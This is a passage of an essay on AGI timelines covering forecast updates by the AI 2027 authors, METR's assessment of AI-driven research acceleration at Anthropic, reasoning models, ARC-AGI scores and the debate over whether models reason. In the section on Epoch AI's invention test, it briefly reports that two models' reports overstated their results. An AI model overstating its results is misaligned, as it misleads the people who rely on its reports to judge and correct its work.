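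The authors described the August changes as slight, though Kokotajlo's median moved by about half a year. They also said explicitly that the dates assume companies go as fast as the technology allows. The August update added a method that uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the authors tracked the uplift minus 1 and assumed that this difference doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20. The difference must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That takes about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

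The date depends heavily on the starting value. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. METR had measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study published in February, and starting from 1.04 delays the date to spring 2030. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The staff survey also has problems. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to disclose what question it had asked its staff and how long they had spent answering.

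Lifland's uncertainty in August was even wider than these dates suggest. He gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

In November the authors considered a harder milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". An AI company with such a system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than trade it for a team of the world's best. Kokotajlo had given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said all the authors now thought it likely in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Nine days later, in *'I was seriously wrong'* on the defence site Defense One, Croxton (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might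 arrive as soon as the next year.

The authors have moved their dates both earlier and later, which suggests that they respond to evidence, but also that any one date may soon change. The biggest reason for the November change was a report on one company.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of model abilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the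 *AI 2027* scenario. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were more aggressive than the other two authors'.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers. METR took no payment and was free to say where redactions affected its conclusions, so the report is better evidence than a company's statement about itself. But the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

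If the higher figure is right, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers a great deal. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, set out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). For example, at Aschenbrenner's rates, computing power and algorithms each add half an order of magnitude a year, for a total of one. If the total doubles while computing power grows as before, algorithms must add one and a half orders of magnitude a year, three times their old rate.

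Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that research output rises with the square root of each. Tripling the output with the same computers then takes nine times the labour. Her range for the increase in labour was four to nine times, and she raised it to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra found the match surprisingly good, but Redwood Research's doubts about the April survey also apply to this figure.

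Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The main argument against assuming it will compound also comes from her own reasoning, which is that as discoveries become harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. Progress accelerates further only if better AI adds research labour faster than the remaining problems get harder, and one year of data from one company isn't enough to show whether it does.

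In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from these figures and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. However, Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the company's estimate, and the share of work AI leads doesn't measure how fast research is moving. If AI takes over the easiest quarter of the tasks, the remaining tasks may still limit the pace.

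In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its AI progress, and its index of abilities had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet at the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI's help made up for research that was getting harder, or if the effect was too recent to show in October's figures.

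Epoch AI tested invention more directly by asking two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

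These findings can all be true if AI is now very good at carrying out research but still weak at deciding what to try. People with good ideas could then test far more of them, and progress could double, even if no model could replace those people. That would make an automated coder by 2027 or 2028 more plausible than a superhuman AI researcher, which has to choose experiments as well as run them. Both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* rely on the superhuman researcher to get from AGI to superintelligence as fast as they describe.

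## Reporting on reasoning models and the claim that AI progress was slowing

Forecasts of AGI around 2027 depend on AI continuing to improve quickly. In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that improvement had slowed sharply because making models bigger no longer helped as much, and that OpenAI and its competitors were changing strategy. Two months earlier, OpenAI had released o1, which improved on earlier models in a way other than being bigger. Kelsey Piper and Sigal Samuel covered the supposed slowdown and the new models for Future Perfect.

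### How reasoning models work

Earlier chatbots began answering every question immediately. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, ChatGPT would use about as much energy on two plus two as on the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous unsolved problem. Its developers had no way to teach it which questions needed more work.

o1 first writes out a chain of thought, a stretch of intermediate working, and then answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Mathematics and programming suit this method because software can check the results. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company wrote that o1 had learned to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and try another approach when one failed.

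OpenAI also published two charts of o1's scores on AIME, an exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. One showed scores rising with the computing power used to train the model, and the other with the computing power it used on each question. Both charts plotted computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required multiplying it again.

Piper gave a simpler comparison in her newsletter, *The power of think, then answer* (2024). OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had solved 13% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the reasoning model had solved 83%. Those figures match the AIME results that OpenAI got by asking each model 64 times and taking the most common answer. The advance was still very large with one attempt per problem, from about 10% for GPT-4o to 74% for o1.

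She also cited an article by Samuel from the same month, which reported that o1 was the first OpenAI model to receive a "medium" rating for risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but it could not guide a beginner through making one. OpenAI's rules barred the company from releasing any model rated above "medium."

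o1 mattered for timelines because it gave developers a second way to turn computing power into ability, just as the first was reportedly giving less. *o1 a technical primer*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, went so far as to conclude that this "removes one of the last hard barriers to AGI". Test scores can't show how many barriers are left, however. The safer conclusion was that a slowdown in the gains from bigger models no longer implied a slowdown in AI, as long as the new method kept working.

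### Piper's prediction and its revision

In "Is AI progress slowing down?", published in December 2024, Piper reported what AI researchers in universities and companies told her about The Information's story. Overall, they led her to expect AI's impact to grow over the next few years even if the gains from scale were shrinking, because businesses had barely begun to use the systems they already had. She scorned sceptics who had "predicted 20 of the last two AI slowdowns".

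She concluded that a transformation of the world by AI was "definitely going to happen", and that existing technology was enough for large, disruptive changes even if nobody ever trained a bigger model. She gave no date. The internet took decades to change the world, she wrote, and AI might too, although many people working on it expected the world to be unrecognizable within a few years. Her argument is consistent with transformative AI arriving in 2028 or in 2060. Her claim that the systems of 2024 were enough can no longer be tested, because companies have since built much stronger ones.

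She was more careful about the slowdown itself. OpenAI had announced better models two weeks after the report, but she warned that nobody outside the company could tell how much of the improvement came from scale, so the report might still be right.

Within a week of her article, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1. Piper took a firmer line in *It's getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting* (January 2025), saying that o3 disproved the talk that AI was hitting a wall. Her main evidence was o3's score of 88% on ARC-AGI, François Chollet's set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. She also said that OpenAI had tuned the model for the test and that a hard question could cost more than $1,000 to answer.

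Piper also argued that the usual benchmarks no longer measured progress well. Once models score near the top of a test, further improvement hardly shows. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88% on the MMLU exam questions and o1 scored 91%, so anyone who followed only that test would have missed the jump on AIME.

TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, which Piper cited, added that many mainstream news sites did not mention o3 in the weeks after its announcement, while the Wall Street Journal, WIRED and the New York Times ran headlines suggesting a slowdown. The journalist who wrote it had predicted in June 2024 that the next generation of language models would disappoint, but he said in a longer post, *Is AI hitting a wall or moving faster than ever*, that reasoning models had changed his mind.

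o3 did refute the broad claim that AI had stopped improving. It didn't refute The Information's narrower report about the gains from bigger models, because its improvement came mainly from elsewhere. Chollet, who had tested o3, agreed with both sides to this extent. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and also wrote that nobody could have achieved it by giving GPT-4 more computing power. Piper's caveat in December was therefore better than her verdict in January.

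### What o3 showed about dates for AGI

The best general evidence in o3's favour was its sudden improvement over earlier models. OpenAI's GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI. Chollet thought those models could only fetch and apply patterns they had already learned, whereas o3 could combine such patterns into a new procedure for an unfamiliar puzzle.

o3 was more expensive than people, whom ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, had paid about $5 a puzzle. With a modest amount of computing power, o3 scored 75.7% at about $26 a puzzle. With 172 times as much, it roughly halved its errors and scored 87.5%, at a cost ARC Prize later put at $4,560 a puzzle.

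OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the puzzles that ARC Prize publishes for practice, and ARC Prize had no version without this training to compare it with. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the o3 released publicly in April 2025 was a different model, which had not been trained directly on the puzzles and used less computing power per question. It scored 53% at its medium setting and often failed to return any answer at its highest setting.

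The same model scored 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles that ARC Prize launched in March 2025. Chollet had warned in December that o3 might score under 30% on the new puzzles, while a smart person would score above 95% without training. He did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks.

None of this showed when transformative AI would arrive. A sudden jump shows that one obstacle was easier to overcome than people thought, but a forecaster also needs to know how many obstacles remain and how long each will take. o3 was a good reason to give earlier years more probability, though it gave little indication of how much more.

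### From 3% to 95.8%

AI took about 15 months to master the harder puzzles. The standings below come from ARC Prize's reports and from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of scores. They include ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026:

| Model and date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 53% | 2.9% | – | – |
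| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | – | 37.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the goal and reach it, and a high score requires doing so in about as few moves as people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups. The standard one is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories.

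OpenAI had pressed for the change, arguing in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official setup had understated what GPT-5.6 could do. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score in the standard setup. TNW also admitted that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8% without telling readers that the setups differed.

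The standard setup discards a model's reasoning after every move, which makes the test harder for models than for people, who remember their earlier moves and the reasons for them. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with this setup, and it is the only one that puts all companies' models on equal terms. It also gives the fairest measure of progress, which was still very fast. OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 70.3% in about four months, and Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored even higher, at 81.2%.

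In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this respect. But it said that Astra was not proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus accepted reports that the model was "a genuine advance", but disputed the claim by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that it was AGI. He expected it to do best where software can check the answers and to have many problems with open-ended work.

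A result from ARC Prize's yearly contest supports their caution. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in 2025 scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. In 2026 four teams passed 85%, according to Faisal, and a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 36% on the public leaderboard. That is close to Claude Opus 4.5's score a year earlier on a different set of the puzzles. Nobody would expect a model that small to do most intellectual work, so a moderate score on ARC-AGI-2 can't require general intelligence.

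Chollet offered a better test in 2024. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The first ARC-AGI lasted about five years before AI passed 85%, the second about 15 months, and the third under six months in the adapted setup. ARC Prize plans a fourth for early 2027, which Faisal says will test the ability to invent new ideas. If ordinary people find that hard too, it will suggest that puzzles easy for people but hard for AI are running out. The test would still not cover long projects or work without clear right answers.

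### Whether imitation can go all the way

High scores don't show how a model arrives at its answers. In *Is AI really thinking and reasoning — or just pretending to?* (February 2025), Samuel put this question to two sceptics and two people who took the models' reasoning more seriously.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, called o1's chain of thought "a kind of meta-mimicry". ChatGPT imitates what people write, and in her view o1 imitates how they work out what to write. Its training data are full of examples of people doing this, such as doctors working towards a diagnosis and judges weighing evidence. OpenAI had not dramatically changed the underlying design, and o1 still got easy questions wrong. Vallor took this as compelling evidence that o1 was not reasoning at all.

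Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute was surprised by how well o3 did on tests and by how much computation it used. People who solved such problems aloud in her experiments said a couple of sentences and then saw the answer. She suspected that the models relied on "a bag of heuristics", or shortcuts. In a well-known case, an AI system seemed to recognize skin cancer but had learned to look for a ruler, because photographs of malignant moles often included one. Mitchell also cited an experiment in which a model solved problems better when it produced meaningless dots before answering, because this gave it extra computation.

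Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, replied that the models generalize less well than people and rely more on memory, but "they're still doing the thing". He explained one of their most mocked failures, a wrong answer to a question about a man, a boat and a goat. The question resembles an old puzzle in which a farmer must also carry a wolf and a cabbage across a river, and the model answered that puzzle instead because it had seen it many times. Models often got the question right when users warned them that it was a trick. He said people make the same kind of mistake when they have just studied a subject and overthink a simple question about it.

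Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, compared the models to physics students. A few students copy the answers, and a rare one understands the subject deeply enough to derive any equation he needs. Most memorize about 25 equations and work out which to use. She said AI is like a student who is not very bright but has memorized 500 equations, and that combining a lot of memory with a little reasoning takes it surprisingly far.

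Greenblatt's explanation weakens Vallor's inference. An error on an easy question shows only that a model failed to reason well that time. Similarly, a correct answer is weak evidence of reasoning if the model could have remembered it, so unfamiliar puzzles and unsolved problems make better tests.

Samuel concluded that AI has "jagged intelligence", a term she took from the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy. People who are good at one kind of problem tend to be good at similar ones, but AI can be brilliant at one task and hopeless at a seemingly similar one. She advised readers to use it for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, as in programming, and to be wary of using it for moral dilemmas. The advice was sound, but she left the question of timing to Cotra.

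Cotra accepted that the models were doing some meta-mimicry but objected to the word "just". She said that when sceptics say AI is just imitating, they often mean that superintelligence must be far away, which doesn't follow. That conclusion depends on a further premise, that imitation stops working somewhere below the best human performance. She imagined AI that was still jagged but whose weakest abilities exceeded those of human experts. AGI would require AI's weakest abilities to improve, but transformative AI might not.

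### The same argument in 2026

The argument resumed in June 2025, when Apple researchers published "The Illusion of Thinking", a paper on how reasoning models fail at harder versions of some problems. Piper replied in Vox's *AI doesn't have to reason to take your job* (2025). She noted that the paper also reported improvement on moderately difficult tasks, and complained that academics who still called the models mimics were not facing AI's most important implications. Her headline applied Cotra's point to jobs instead of superintelligence.

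A year later, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reported that researchers still disagreed about how the models work, though none denied that the models produced significant and accurate results. In May 2026, an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, on its first attempt.

Evidence had grown against reading a chain of thought as a record of reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct working with incorrect or irrelevant text, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. Another team found that 30% to 60% of the steps in leading open models' working had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Kambhampati hypothesizes that the models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer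 to pattern matching. If he is right, the intermediate text would work somewhat like mumbling to jog one's memory.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed Apple's results as the product of a training quirk in obsolete models, and said models from GPT-5.5 onwards did not have the problem. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought. Many of the critical studies used smaller, open models, and the researchers accepted that their findings might not apply to the best commercial ones.

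For timelines, the unit distance proof matters more than what the process behind it is called. A model can't retrieve a whole proof that nobody has written, but if Kambhampati is right, it can assemble one from pieces of other proofs, and this process now produces results that mathematicians had failed to find. That makes it much harder to argue that imitation must fall short of the best human work, at least in fields where someone can check the result.

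Mitchell's doubts still apply outside those fields. She told Quanta that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust a system. A model that depends on shortcuts may fail without warning when a shortcut stops working, and in much of law, management or politics nobody will notice for years. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive should therefore depend more on whether ability in checkable subjects carries over to other subjects than on whether AI "really" reasons.

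### Piper's review of the slowdown claims

By December 2025 Piper was writing for The Argument. In *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (2025), she reviewed predictions for the year and concluded that AI was not "even slowing down". She thought many forecasts had failed because the people making them disliked AI and assumed it must therefore be incompetent or useless. She did not object to the dislike, but said "it makes you really bad at predicting it". She was just as critical of people who liked technology and assumed that AI would make everyone richer without much disruption.

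As an example of greater honesty, Piper described a chart based on work by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. One line showed income per person rising about tenfold by 2034, another showed it falling to zero after human extinction, and a third continued the existing trend. Piper called the forecast "almost comically unhelpful", but preferred it to confident predictions based on mood.

Her judgement about the slowdown has held up well. Five days before she published, the best commercial model had scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and within a year the best score was above 95%. But her explanation applies to only some of the sceptics. Mitchell and Kambhampati base their doubts on experiments, and dislike of AI has no bearing on whether those experiments are sound.

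The difficulty that Piper described in January 2025 has also continued. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. Scores level off when models reach the top of a test, whether or not AI is still improving, so a real slowdown would now be harder to recognize than in 2024.
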